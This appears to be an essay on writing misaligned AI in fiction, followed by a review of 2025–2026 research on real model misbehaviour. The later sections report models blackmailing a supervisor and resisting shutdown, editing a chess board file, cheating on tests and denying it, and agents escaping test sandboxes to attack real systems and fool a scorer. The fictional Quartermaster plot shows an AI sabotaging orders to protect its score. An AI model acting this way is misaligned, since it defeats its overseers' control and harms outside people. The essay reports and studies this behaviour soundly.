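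Vinge concluded that writers should keep their supermen offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. He added an option Campbell hadn't mentioned, a senile superman, which an episode of the television series *Quark* had used for comedy. He also thought the problem went beyond fiction, because people trying to imagine greater intelligences are less like Mark Twain, who was bright enough to predict television, than like a dog, which never could. Yudkowsky turned this into a rule, which he called Vinge's Law, that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors, because an author would have to be that smart to know how such a character would think.

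Classics of Science Fiction's *If we can't imagine human superintelligence can we describe it in fiction* (2025) calls Campbell's view silly, since his magazine described space travel decades before NASA and atomic bombs before 1945. The comparison isn't quite fair. A writer can describe a rocket without being able to build one, and few readers will miss the engineering, but a brilliant plan has to appear on the page, where any reader can check it. The blog's argument addresses a different claim, that nobody can describe what superintelligence is like from the inside. An author writing about misalignment rarely has to describe that experience but still has to show the plan.

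### What Yudkowsky's guide proposes

Yudkowsky had long disliked the way fiction treats clever people. In *Hero Licensing*, a dialogue in which he appears as a character, he says he wants to see it "done right just once", even if he has to write the story himself. His guide to writing intelligent characters gives three ways to cheat Vinge's Law. The author can plant useful things in earlier chapters for a problem the character must solve on the spot, and can choose only puzzles the character can solve. The author can also decree that an idea that sounds good will work, though such ideas often fail in real life.

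In the episode *Characters Who Are Smarter Than You Are* of Writing Excuses, a podcast by working writers, the novelist Dan Wells describes a solution he set up in advance. In his novel *Bluescreen*, a gamer and hacker with no combat skills has to stop two gangs shooting at each other. Wells had already established that everyone has a computer in their head and that pop-up advertisements can intrude on their vision, so she blinds the gangs with advertisements. He took a few days to think of this, and she does it in seconds. If he spent three eight-hour days on it and she spent ten seconds, she solved the problem 8,640 times as fast as he did.

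That makes her quick, but no deeper a thinker than Wells. Arbital credits the novelist Larry Niven with the same distinction between speed and depth: a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months, but a superhumanly intelligent character is very hard to write. Yudkowsky says that an author can sometimes get out more intelligence than he put in as labour but "cannot get something for nothing", and he thinks Hollywood's stock geniuses are an attempt to do that.

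Speed alone may make an AI character formidable enough for a plot. Authors can make a human character seem cleverer by spending hours on what the character works out in moments, and this trick is close to realistic for an AI because software can be very fast. A machine that thought no better than its author, but 8,640 times as fast, could do nearly twenty-four years of thinking in a day. It would be a frightening opponent, and Vinge's Law doesn't prevent an author from writing it, because only its speed is beyond the author's own.

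*On rationalist fiction* (2015), a blogger's summary and critique of Yudkowsky's method, lists several other rules, which have more to do with honesty than with brilliance. Characters act in their own interest unless they have a lasting reason not to. Readers learn how the world works and which tools are available before either matters to the plot. The author avoids using bow ties and technobabble as signs of genius, gives both sides of a conflict a reasonable case, and explains the reasoning behind important decisions.

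Most of these rules carry over to a machine with small changes. The machine's equivalent of the bow tie is the flat voice and the glowing red lens. The rule about setting out the reasoning is riskier with a superintelligence, because each step on the page gives readers another chance to notice the author's limits. It is safer to follow the reasoning of the people trying to work out what the machine is doing. The blogger also finds the intellectual justifications of imaginary conflicts over imaginary resources rather dull, which is awkward for AI safety writers because instrumental goals tend to produce conflicts over resources.

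The blogger's best objection is that nobody is rational all the time. Thinking clearly takes food, sleep and time, and if every character does it in every scene, the story becomes a predictable game. This human limit helps the author of an AI plot, because people can make mistakes from exhaustion rather than stupidity, while the machine never gets tired.

When Vaniver (2016) shared *Yudkowsky's Guide to Writing Intelligent Characters* on LessWrong, a commenter said the horror film *Oculus* meets many of its guidelines. The film is a better model for an AI film than it sounds. Its villain is a haunted mirror that works by altering what people perceive. The heroine prepares sensibly, with cameras, alarms and a heavy anchor that will smash the mirror unless somebody keeps resetting a timer. She still loses, because she is hallucinating in front of the mirror when the anchor swings.

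### Knowing the result without the moves

As a mind gets stronger, observers become less sure of its next action and more sure of the final result. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is an example. Anyone who could predict its moves exactly could play as well as it did by making the same moves. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on LessWrong, points out that Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to foresee its moves but still knew it would try to win.

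A spectator who barely knows the rules of chess can look up two players' ratings and, if the gap is large, predict the result with great confidence without any idea of the next move. In the Elo system, a player rated d points above the opponent has an expected score of E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players each have an expected score of 0.5. With an advantage of 400 points, the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and with 800 points it is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99.

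A screenwriter can also use the formula to work out the machine's advantage from its results in the plot. If the characters call the machine a superintelligence but the heroes beat it in three encounters out of ten, its score is 0.7, which corresponds to an advantage of only about 150 points. Many club players have a rival at the same club who is better than them by that much. If the machine does have a 400-point advantage and there are no draws, the heroes have a 1 in 11 chance of winning each encounter and a 1 in 1,331 chance of winning three in a row. At 800 points, the chance of three wins in a row is about one in a million. Even one human victory needs a good explanation, and by the third the machine no longer seems clever to the audience.

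Odd behaviour doesn't make a machine look clever either. *Vingean uncertainty* describes a player called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random, using the probabilities you would have given to Deep Blue's possible moves in that position. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. You suspect you have missed something when Deep Blue makes a strange move, but you relax when RandomBlue makes one.

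An audience can tell a clever machine's moves from random ones only if it knows what the machine is after and sees it get there. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will reach the airport. If he didn't know the destination, the turns would look random to him. A mystery can hide the machine's goal until the end, but then everything the machine did has to make sense in hindsight.

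Professional Go players who watched AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, thought it was making mistakes. According to an analysis published by the Future of Life Institute, they expected a strong player to build up a visible lead in territory. AlphaGo's objective was to win, and a big early lead turned out not to be the best way to do that. A novelist can have an expert call the machine's move a blunder and discover its purpose much later. This probably works once per book. If every setback turns out to have been part of the machine's plan, readers can't believe that any setback is real, and they stop worrying about what happens next.

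### Where the chess comparison fails

Chess players start with equal pieces, but in most AI stories people start with nearly everything, including the machine's electricity supply. The machine is like a grandmaster who begins without most of his pieces, and no rating table covers that case. A rating also applies only to the game and the group of players in which somebody measured it, and nobody has measured one for running a city.

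Other differences favour the machine. Yudkowsky writes that a novice facing a top chess program can't imagine what it will do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and tip the board over. Nobody can assume the same of a machine that acts in the wider world. At worst, it wins by using facts that nobody else knows. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house could see the point of running river water over nearby surfaces, but wouldn't recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution. This is awkward for authors, because the most realistic superhuman move might look like nonsense. If the machine wins the war with an incomprehensible move, readers can't tell whether the author was rigorous or ran out of ideas.

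Even a very clever machine can't foresee everything. AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* shows how quickly small errors grow when a ball bounces between round pins. With realistic sizes, each collision multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's path by five. If the uncertainty starts at the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, after twelve collisions it is 5¹² times larger, or about 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the 2-centimetre radius of a pin, so the ball might hit or miss the next one. A plan that relies on a waitress dropping a tray at 9.14 is therefore bad writing, however clever the planner is supposed to be, and a really clever planner would choose one that works whether or not she drops it.

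### Plotting for a mind you don't have

The most useful thing an author can do is decide what the machine can do before deciding what happens. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* breaks up the vague idea of an advanced machine into separate abilities. Knowing that it has an off switch is one, for example, and reasoning backwards from its goals to actions in many different fields is another. A writer can give a machine either of these and withhold the other. For the factory, the list might look like this:

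| | The factory can | The factory cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Spend £20,000 on an order without a signature | Open a bank account |
| Messages | Write and telephone as the company | Turn up to a meeting |
| Sight | See every corridor and the loading bay | See past the gate |
| Planning | Schedule suppliers a year ahead | Guess why anyone would turn down good money |
| Survival | Run for six hours on batteries | Run on computers anywhere else |

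The ending will probably come from the limits in the right-hand column. The list won't work in the story if an engineer recites it in the first act, so each limit has to come up in passing, by causing somebody a small problem. In chapter two, for example, a lorry might wait all night outside the gate because the factory hasn't detected it.

The author then has to keep to the list, which gets hard near the end, when the heroes need to survive. Scriptnotes' *On Competence* (2026), an episode of a podcast by the screenwriters John August and Craig Mazin, uses a definition of competence from the blogger Iris Meredith. A competent person knows good results from bad ones in some field, generally wants the good ones, and has at least one method of getting them. A misaligned machine typically fails only the second test. Meredith also distinguishes people who have no idea what they are doing from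 people who know what to do and don't do it. Burnout or a badly run workplace can explain the second failing in a person but not in a machine, yet film AIs tend to develop it in the last act. For example, a machine that listened through every telephone in the first hour fails to hear the heroes making plans next to one in the second hour.

An author can also make the opposite mistake and add abilities as the plot needs them. In *Genius Characters*, jdlear says that when a character's genius spreads to every field the story requires, the character stops feeling like a specific person and becomes "a universal problem-solving tool". A machine that learns can get stronger, but readers should see it learning and have some idea how fast. Keeping its abilities strictly consistent may leave the heroes with no way to win. The author then has to give them a victory that depends on a limit readers already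 know about, or let them lose.

In *How does one write a character smarter than oneself?*, SF., a user of a writers' question-and-answer site, recommends writing the story backwards. SF. compares this to setting a maths exercise, where you start with the answer, 2, then add expressions that equal zero and multiply by others that equal one until it looks difficult. SF. had detective stories in mind, but the method also suits a scheming machine's plan. Say the factory survives because the inspectors' closure order expires at midnight on Friday. It has to stop anyone from pressing the button before then, so the wall has to be up by Thursday. The builder needs his instructions a week earlier, and the factory must have learned of the visit before that, from an email on a system it can read. The author then writes these events in chronological order, so that the factory seems to have planned for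 everything.

Backward planning tends to produce plots that are too neat. If a plan has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of working, the plan has only a 35% chance, and a clever machine would know that. If every step has an independent fallback that is just as reliable, each step works 99% of the time and the plan about 90%. So the author should ask at each step what the machine would have done if it had failed. Letting one step fail in front of the reader, with the fallback already under way, shows the machine's intelligence better than a plan in which nothing goes wrong.

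An author can also give the machine more information than its opponents have, which is easy to justify if the machine reads all the company's post. This fails when readers don't get the information either. Wells complains about mysteries in which the detective reveals an offshore account that nobody has mentioned. He prefers "The Red-Headed League", where Sherlock Holmes interviews a man only to look at the knees of his trousers, which are dirty because the man has been digging a tunnel. Readers knew about the knees, so they could have worked out what he was doing.

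An author who doesn't know enough may be able to draw on someone else's expertise. Mary Robinette Kowal, another of the podcast's hosts, leaves blanks in her manuscripts for experts to fill in. Yasunari Kawabata based *The Master of Go* on a real match he had reported for a newspaper, so the moves in the novel reflect the real players' skill. An author in 2026 can also ask a language model for ideas, an option Vinge didn't have. That loosens Vinge's Law, though the author still has to be able to tell a good plan from a bad one and explain it to readers.

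### Keeping the machine offstage

Many writers will prefer Vinge's own solution and leave the cleverest thinking out of sight. In *Writing a Super Intelligent AI*, AnoE contrasts Vinge with Iain M. Banks. Banks's AIs run enormous spaceships and can talk to thousands of people at once, but each is an individual with opinions and dislikes. The hostile AI in Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* is incomprehensible, and readers know it only by its effects and by comparison with the people fighting it. Vinge's approach suits a misaligned machine better, because a machine as charming as Banks's soon acquires human feelings as well.

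When a character's reasoning stays offstage, her intelligence has to show in how the other characters treat her. Kowal has dyscalculia and, by her own account, cannot do arithmetic, yet the heroine of *The Calculating Stars* is a mathematical prodigy. Everyone in the book takes the heroine's ability for granted, so Kowal could usually just give the answers. The heroine explains a formula at length in only one scene, to a congressional hearing that can't follow it, and Kowal took that formula from the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. Wells compares such scenes to the moment in a horror film when the monster finally appears. If the mathematics had turned out to be simple, showing it would have been worse than leaving it out.

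Vinge also limited his machines by geography. Several of his novels take place in a galaxy with a Slow Zone, a region where superhuman intelligence cannot exist, so ordinary people still have a part in the story. He told Strange Horizons that in hard science fiction you can often see where an author has introduced something to keep the background intelligible. When Prometheus (1999) asked how much of the Slow Zone's pessimism was realistic and how much was a narrative device, he replied that the great unknown was whether hardware would keep improving and produce superhuman intelligence at all. The factory's inability to run on other computers is a smaller limit of the same kind, and it works only if it also gets in somebody's way when the plot doesn't need it to.

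### A machine with gaps

An author can avoid much of this trouble by making the machine brilliant at some things and poor at others. Yudkowsky observes that an AI can be unpredictable without being cleverer than people overall, if it searches possibilities that people find hard to handle. Such a machine can surprise everyone in the story without requiring the author to imagine a superior mind. Its weaknesses also provide good scenes, and jdlear would rather watch a genius reach the limits of her competence than watch her pretend she has none.

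The usual mistake is to reveal the gap in the machine's abilities in the last ten minutes, when it looks contrived to save the heroes. The gap should do damage earlier, including to people the machine has no reason to harm. A capable machine would also notice its own gaps and hire people to fill them, which gives the author more human characters and the machine another way to go wrong. For example, the factory AI might offer the builder triple pay to come back on Sunday and put up a second wall, because it cannot guess why anyone would turn down good money. The builder has been wondering about the first wall all week, and the offer prompts him to call the inspectors.

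## How should the people, the company and the pace of events be written?

The builder who rings the inspectors is close to the hero that one reader of *Someone should fund an AGI Blockbuster* wanted. After somebody joked that the film should send Yudkowsky back in time to warn everyone, the reader said they didn't want hero worship and asked for "a normal person" instead. A builder suits the part because he doesn't know enough about instrumental convergence for the script to have him explain it. He also has a van to pay for, so he has a good reason to take triple pay and keep quiet.

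Ordinary people can't do much about a superintelligence. A commenter in the same thread sketched a film in which a man hears about ChatGPT in his living room in 2022, worries for 45 minutes of screen time and does nothing. The world ends, and the credits roll for the entire human species. A narrator who lives outside the universe then objects, rewinds, and has the man study alignment, protest or ring his representatives. The world still ends in nearly every version. This makes the hero active, but by the third loop the audience has learned that nothing he does matters. It would be simpler to give him one useful thing within his reach, as with the builder, who can't out-think the factory but knows what is behind the plasterboard.

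### Starting in the present

In the blockbuster post's mid-2025 opening, a few people worry about AI while everyone else follows wars, Trump and celebrity quarrels. The companies and billionaires have thinly disguised names, such as "OpenBrain" and "Nole Tusk". A commenter gave a good reason for starting this way. If the film goes on to show events that are likely to happen soon, viewers will think back to it when those events happen.

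Films take years to make, so details that are current when the script is written will be old by the time audiences see them. The clumsy chatbots of mid-2025 are already dated. Details like a shared password or a dull procurement meeting will date more slowly.

For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars about the AI stories they thought were missing. One said that AI does much of its useful work in factories, farms, supply chains and postal sorting, settings that storytellers seldom write about. Another suggested replacing the word "AI" with "software" to see whether the story still makes sense. A plot in which the software keeps ordering conveyor belts passes this test, but one in which the software hates us doesn't.

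In a dull setting, dangerous technology can also arrive as a convenience. In the post's example, governments and companies use drones for mundane jobs, people grudgingly get used to them, and somebody later connects them to the latest AI models. By the time the drones become dangerous, the writer doesn't have to explain where they came from. The example becomes less convincing when the drones spray cities with biological weapons, because they are then another version of the robot army.

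### Escalation that viewers can follow

The post attributes the public's calm partly to normalcy bias, the expectation that life will go on much as before, and partly to people's poor grasp of exponential growth. That is why the build-up is very slow and the end is sudden. Suppose a machine's abilities double every ten minutes of a two-hour film. After an hour it has reached 1/64 of its final level, and half of the total growth comes in the last ten minutes. If the film followed that curve, hardly anything would seem to change for the first hour, and later events would move too fast for anyone to take in.

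One way around this is to keep returning to the same job. In January, the machine drafts an order and a clerk corrects it. In March she signs without corrections, in June she gets a copy afterwards, and in August somebody else's coat is on her chair. Viewers can judge the machine's progress by how much of her work is left, without needing a graph.

The length of the story depends on what the author thinks could happen. Axios' *First look* (2026) covered a proposal for an international slowdown, whose supporters wanted the development of superintelligence to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". A single year suits a film because the same people can stay in their jobs throughout. A decade suits a long novel or a television series, where things can also go wrong because the people who understood the early warnings change jobs and their successors inherit a system that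 nobody remembers approving.

The story should convey all of this without a lecture. The post says a film can manage without "some MIT professor played by Leonardo DiCaprio" at a blackboard in front of national security advisers. One commenter thought a narrator could be just as bad. The commenter admired the short film *That Alien Message* but doubted that it would persuade anyone, because it has nobody for viewers to feel protective of and its narration leaves them no room to form their own opinion. Max Harms, whose novel *Red Heart* (2025) is about China and AGI, recommends that when authors are unsure of something, they raise the question and let readers think about it before the plot answers it. For example, two engineers could disagree about an odd line in a log, and the scene could end before either turns out to be right.

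### Noessel's count of the missing stories

Christopher Noessel, a designer who worked at IBM, runs a blog about the interfaces in science fiction films. At a retreat in Norway in 2017, he ran a workshop on which AI stories people should be telling but aren't. He turned it into a study, *Untold AI* (2018), which covers 119 films and television shows, from *Metropolis* to *Black Mirror*. In *Untold AI video*, the announcement of a talk he gave in 2020, he wrote that most people know AI through science fiction.

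For each one, Noessel asked what it implied that people should do about AI now, and he ended up with 35 lessons, or "takeaways". He then went through nine manifestos and books by people who think about AI professionally, boiled them down to 49 recommendations, and checked which of the lessons matched. He also averaged the Rotten Tomatoes scores (the percentage of critics who liked a film) of the shows that taught each lesson. Some of the results in *Untold AI* bear directly on the advice to writers:

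| Lesson | Rank by frequency, out of 35 | Average critics' score |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be a useful servant | 1 | 71% |
| Evil people will use AI for evil | 2 | 60% |
| AI will try to subjugate us | 3 | 68% |
| AI will be evil | 7 | 64% |
| AI will suddenly develop feelings or sentience | 10 | 42% |
| Humans will not matter to AI | 15 | 76% |
| AI will pursue its goal by unreasonable means | 23 | 60% |
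| AI will resist changes to a harmful goal | 25 | 53% |
| AI will interpret instructions in surprising ways | 26 | 52% |

The complaint about evil machines is fair, though Noessel found that film-makers had mostly given them up, apart from the Terminator series. The motives that the advisers recommend were rare, and critics liked the shows that used them slightly less. Each motive appeared in so few shows that a couple of bad films could account for the low scores. Indifference to humans, which is close to what the advisers want, did well. About 74% of the AIs on screen were robots, according to *Untold AI*.

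Of the 49 recommendations, 22 appeared in the films and shows Noessel surveyed and 27 didn't. The number missing rose to 29 when he added two more manifestos. Nobody in these films and shows appeals a machine's ruling to a human, learns how confident the machine was, works out who is legally liable, or develops measurements that would show an AI becoming dangerous. Noessel thought film-makers avoided showing how AI is built because the work is slow and repetitive, and usually ends up as a montage. He was more puzzled that nobody had written about monitoring AI, since police and courtroom dramas offer ready-made plots for it. His best guess was that an audience has to understand the AI before it can understand the person monitoring it.

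Noessel did the tagging himself and called it "much more of a craft than a science". His sources included a book by Armstrong and the mission statement of Yudkowsky's institute, so his conclusions unsurprisingly resemble theirs. Several of the missing items, such as funding more research, would probably not attract an audience as stories. The list is most useful as a source of jobs for characters, such as auditor, tester, liability lawyer or the person who reads the logs.

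Noessel also ranked the shows. He gave each one a point for every lesson that matched a recommendation, took off five for every myth, and multiplied the total by its critics' score. *Person of Interest*, a television series about rival surveillance systems, won easily. Its five seasons left room for flashbacks about how its machine was built. An episode about an automated factory came seventh. *2001* came fourth and *The Terminator* eighth, which counts somewhat against advising writers to forget both films. Noessel pointed out that *The Terminator* at least shows why people would want to be able to switch Skynet off.

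### The company

Several of the scholars Chubb and colleagues interviewed noticed that the designers, programmers and operators of fictional AIs are often invisible. Their absence turns the story into humans against a machine and lets everyone blame the computer. One scholar described HAL's ranking of the mission above the crew's lives in *2001* as "an error of specification". Somebody must have written that specification, but the film never shows them doing it.

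When film-makers show the people responsible for an AI, they often make them geniuses. For *Who Makes AI?*, Cave, Dihal and colleagues studied 142 influential films from 1920 to 2020 and found 116 AI scientists. They classed 38 as geniuses, and all but nine of the 116 were male. A corporation made the AI in 32 of the films and the military in ten, but 22 of those 32 corporate films still had an individual scientist in charge. In *Ex Machina*, Nathan owns a giant search company, yet he builds his robots alone in a house that visitors can reach only by helicopter. The company pays for the house but otherwise has little to do with the plot.

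The other stock figure is the greedy executive. Harms complains that in fiction every environmental catastrophe is the result of corporate greed, and he thinks such habits teach readers a false picture of how the world works. He doesn't mind a simplified conflict if readers can tell that the author simplified it on purpose. For *Red Heart*, he enjoyed writing several kinds of Chinese communist whose views he rejects. An author could treat the head of an AI company the same way by giving her an argument that the author finds hard to answer.

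Competition gives characters a reason to carry on despite a warning. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, gives the leading company two rivals, each only a month behind. If its chief executive stops for a month to investigate a warning, she loses the lead, perhaps to somebody more careless. Governments can reason in the same way. The columnist Ross Douthat asked JD Vance, the US vice president, whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

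The staff should have good reasons to ignore the warnings. Suppose the company runs a thousand checks a year, and one of them is on a model that is hiding something. The alarm catches such a model 90% of the time, but it also goes off by mistake in 1% of the other checks. Staff will see about ten false alarms a year and at most one real one, so each alarm has roughly an 8% chance of being real. If each investigation stops work for three days, the false alarms alone take up a month, which is the company's whole lead.

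An 8% chance of disaster would still justify spending three days, so the writer also has to make the likely harm look small to the characters. Perhaps last year's real alarm was about a model that had skipped some tests and reported that it had run them. Everyone was annoyed, somebody fixed it, and work went on. An engineer who remembers that will probably let the next alarm wait until Monday.

In a company, a disastrous decision can be made up of several small ones. An engineer makes the alarm less sensitive because it keeps waking people up. Her manager moves the safety review to the week after the launch. A lawyer removes the word "deception" from the report because he isn't sure what it would commit the company to, and the board sees a green square on a slide. Each of them could defend what they did. A faceless company works no better in a story than a faceless machine, so viewers need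 to know these people before the choice arrives. *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario with two endings, places the choice in a single meeting, where an oversight committee decides whether to slow down. A screenwriter could make a strong scene of that meeting, especially if the member viewers like best has the casting vote.

### A stock pitch, rewritten

In the unrevised plot, the Pentagon switches on a defence computer. It becomes conscious, decides that mankind is a disease, and builds an army of robots. The maverick genius who designed it leads the survivors in blowing up its core.

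In the revised version, an army buys a program called Quartermaster and scores it on how many units could fight at an hour's notice. Sergeant Ellen Marsh, who orders tyres, likes the program because her tyres now come early. Quartermaster can't read paper, so a handwritten request for blankets goes missing and a platoon sleeps cold.

In spring, the government agrees to stand down half its units, which would halve the score. Quartermaster books the troop trains in for repairs, questions signatures on the orders, and forwards every true report of enemy movements to the officers most likely to worry. When an alarm goes off at the contractor, the manager schedules a review for after the contract renewal, because the last ten alarms were false and a rival is a month behind.

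For six months, it all looks like ordinary army muddle. Then the other side notices that nobody has left, and mobilises. With war hours away, Marsh writes out the stand-down orders by hand, gets a general to sign them, and sends them by motorcycle.

| Advice | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Hatred | A readiness score |
| Means | Robots | Bookings, queries and emails |
| Capability | Whatever the plot needs | Cannot read paper, from the first winter on |
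| People | A lone genius | A sergeant, and a manager with a reasonable excuse |
| Pace | Overnight | Six months of muddle, then one bad night |

The rewrite has lost the villain, the robots and the explosion, which would have made up most of the trailer. The threat is now a war rather than extinction, and viewers have to understand a readiness score before anything frightens them. Marsh wins when a motorcyclist hands over an envelope, and the studio will ask whether a chase could be added.

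## Do real AI systems behave as the advice says fictional ones should?

Quartermaster is imaginary, but by late 2026 researchers had put many real language models in similar positions, with a task to finish and a rule in the way. Most of the advice to writers predates these experiments, so the advisers were largely guessing. They guessed well about methods and fairly well about motives, but less well about how a misbehaving machine would come across, since real models often explain themselves in ordinary English and can be bad at hiding what they have done.

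### Blackmail and the off switch

Thorstad describes an experiment published in 2025 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Claude 4 had access to fictional emails, from which it could work out that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and that the supervisor was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor called off the shutdown.

The model used harmful means to stay switched on and needed only some emails to do so, much as the advisers recommend for fictional AIs. However, the researchers had arranged the scene as a screenwriter would, with a deadline and one piece of compromising information. The result is good evidence that a model can do this, but poor evidence of how often one would in an office where nobody had planted the emails.

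In a simpler test, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, asked 13 leading models to work through a list of maths problems, using a command to call up each new one. Partway through, the models were told that the next use of the command would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

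How often the models resisted shutdown depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted 2% of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67% when the researchers added that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. It fell to 2% when they said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

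A team at Google DeepMind then repeated the test with clearer wording on three leading models. Resistance disappeared once the team explained to the models how to shut themselves down. It also disappeared when the team told them they were being shut down to be wiped out and replaced by a more capable system.

A machine in a film would fight hardest after hearing that. The models' compliance is strong evidence against a survival instinct, as Zador and LeCun would expect. But it doesn't fit Russell's coffee robot very well either, because that robot would disable its off switch however clearly someone explained the request. A simpler explanation is that the models had two instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and misjudged which mattered more.

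Besides the low stakes, Thorstad points out that this was a single task and that Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance. He slightly understates the problem with the other two models, which resisted nearly every time until they were told not to. An army that bought Quartermaster might not think to give it that instruction. All three models date from 2025, so the percentages describe systems several generations behind those of late 2026.

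### A model that turned nasty

The advisers mostly agree that a realistic AI is not a villain, but in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues came close to creating a villainous one. They took models that developers had already trained to behave well and trained them further on computer code with security holes. According to the follow-up study *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open Chinese model. It did not appear when the researchers used secure code, or when they presented insecure code as teaching material.

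The training data is the most useful part for a writer. The code was insecure in both cases, and only the apparent reason for writing it differed. Perhaps the models learned not only to write bad code but also to act like someone who would give another person dangerous code without a warning.

The finding by Betley and colleagues complicates the rule against evil machines. A machine can turn hostile because of the files it was trained on, without becoming conscious or having a grievance. This gives a screenwriter who wants a nasty AI a backstory that researchers would accept, though it is duller than a computer becoming conscious. But Betley and colleagues recorded hostile talk, not a hostile plan. A machine that insults everyone would also be bad at conspiring, since its owners would probably soon replace it.

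Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, mentions a related finding that Anthropic published in August 2026. Models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. That pattern suits a slow plot better because the early signs are minor.

### Cheating

Researchers have much more evidence about cheating than about blackmail. They call it reward hacking when a system passes an automated check without doing the job properly. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) retells an early example from Palisade, which told models to win a chess game against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. o3 never won fairly. It tampered with 88% of its games, which it could do by editing the file that stored the board. That is fairly close to tipping the board over, which Yudkowsky's novice could trust a chess program not to do. An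 earlier model, o1-preview, attempted something similar in 36% of 123 games.

The chess test was unusual because the losing models had no honest way to succeed. Later tests used tasks that a model could complete without cheating. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside the scope of the task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

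Someone in any such film will ask why the engineers don't just tell the machine not to cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, a study from the security company Dreadnode, tested this by giving 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under those instructions, and four models cheated more after a warning. Telling the machine not to cheat therefore helps a good deal, and a script in which nobody has tried it will look careless.

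The newest figures come from a security start-up that launched a public record of its own safety tests in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Together with the rates that Faisal reports, it gives this range:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
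| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small gaps in this table mean little. For example, the range of uncertainty for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself. But the gap between top and bottom is far too wide to be chance, and it undermines any story in which all AI systems behave the same way. A writer could have a company get into trouble because it bought the cheaper model.

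The newer models in the table also cheat less than their predecessors from the same company, so a film in which every machine cheats constantly may look dated by the time it comes out. But a low rate can still support a plot. A business whose agents do a thousand jobs a day and cheat on 0.8% of them would get about eight dishonest results a day, with no obvious way to identify them.

### Tests that reached real people

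In 2026, several of these tests had real-world effects. In an AISI exercise, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately left internet access on, as was their standard practice at the time, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases were off. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

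AISI reported this in August, on the same day that OpenAI disclosed two further cases involving its own models. Among the cases disclosed that day, one agent had faked identities to plant malware and another had broken into a real website (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). These cases support the advice to do without a robot body, since neither agent had one or appears to have needed one. The faked identities also resemble the factory's trick of ordering a wall under the company's name.

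Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other incidents, found in the company's own records, in which Claude models gained access to outside companies' systems without permission. In each one, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had given it a real connection. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

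None of the advisers suggested a plot in which a machine does real damage because a source it has good reason to trust has told it that nothing around it is real. *WarGames* (1983) came close, with a military computer that treats nuclear war as a game. The person responsible in such a plot is whoever ticked the wrong box, which also fits the advice to give the humans ordinary failings.

The biggest incident was in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. There were roughly 1,200 agents, according to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but found a way to communicate, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents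 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

The seven hundred agents were something like a robot army, but they broke the law over an exam mark, which is an unlikely motive for a film. Some also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which doesn't fit the usual picture of a machine protecting a single goal of its own.

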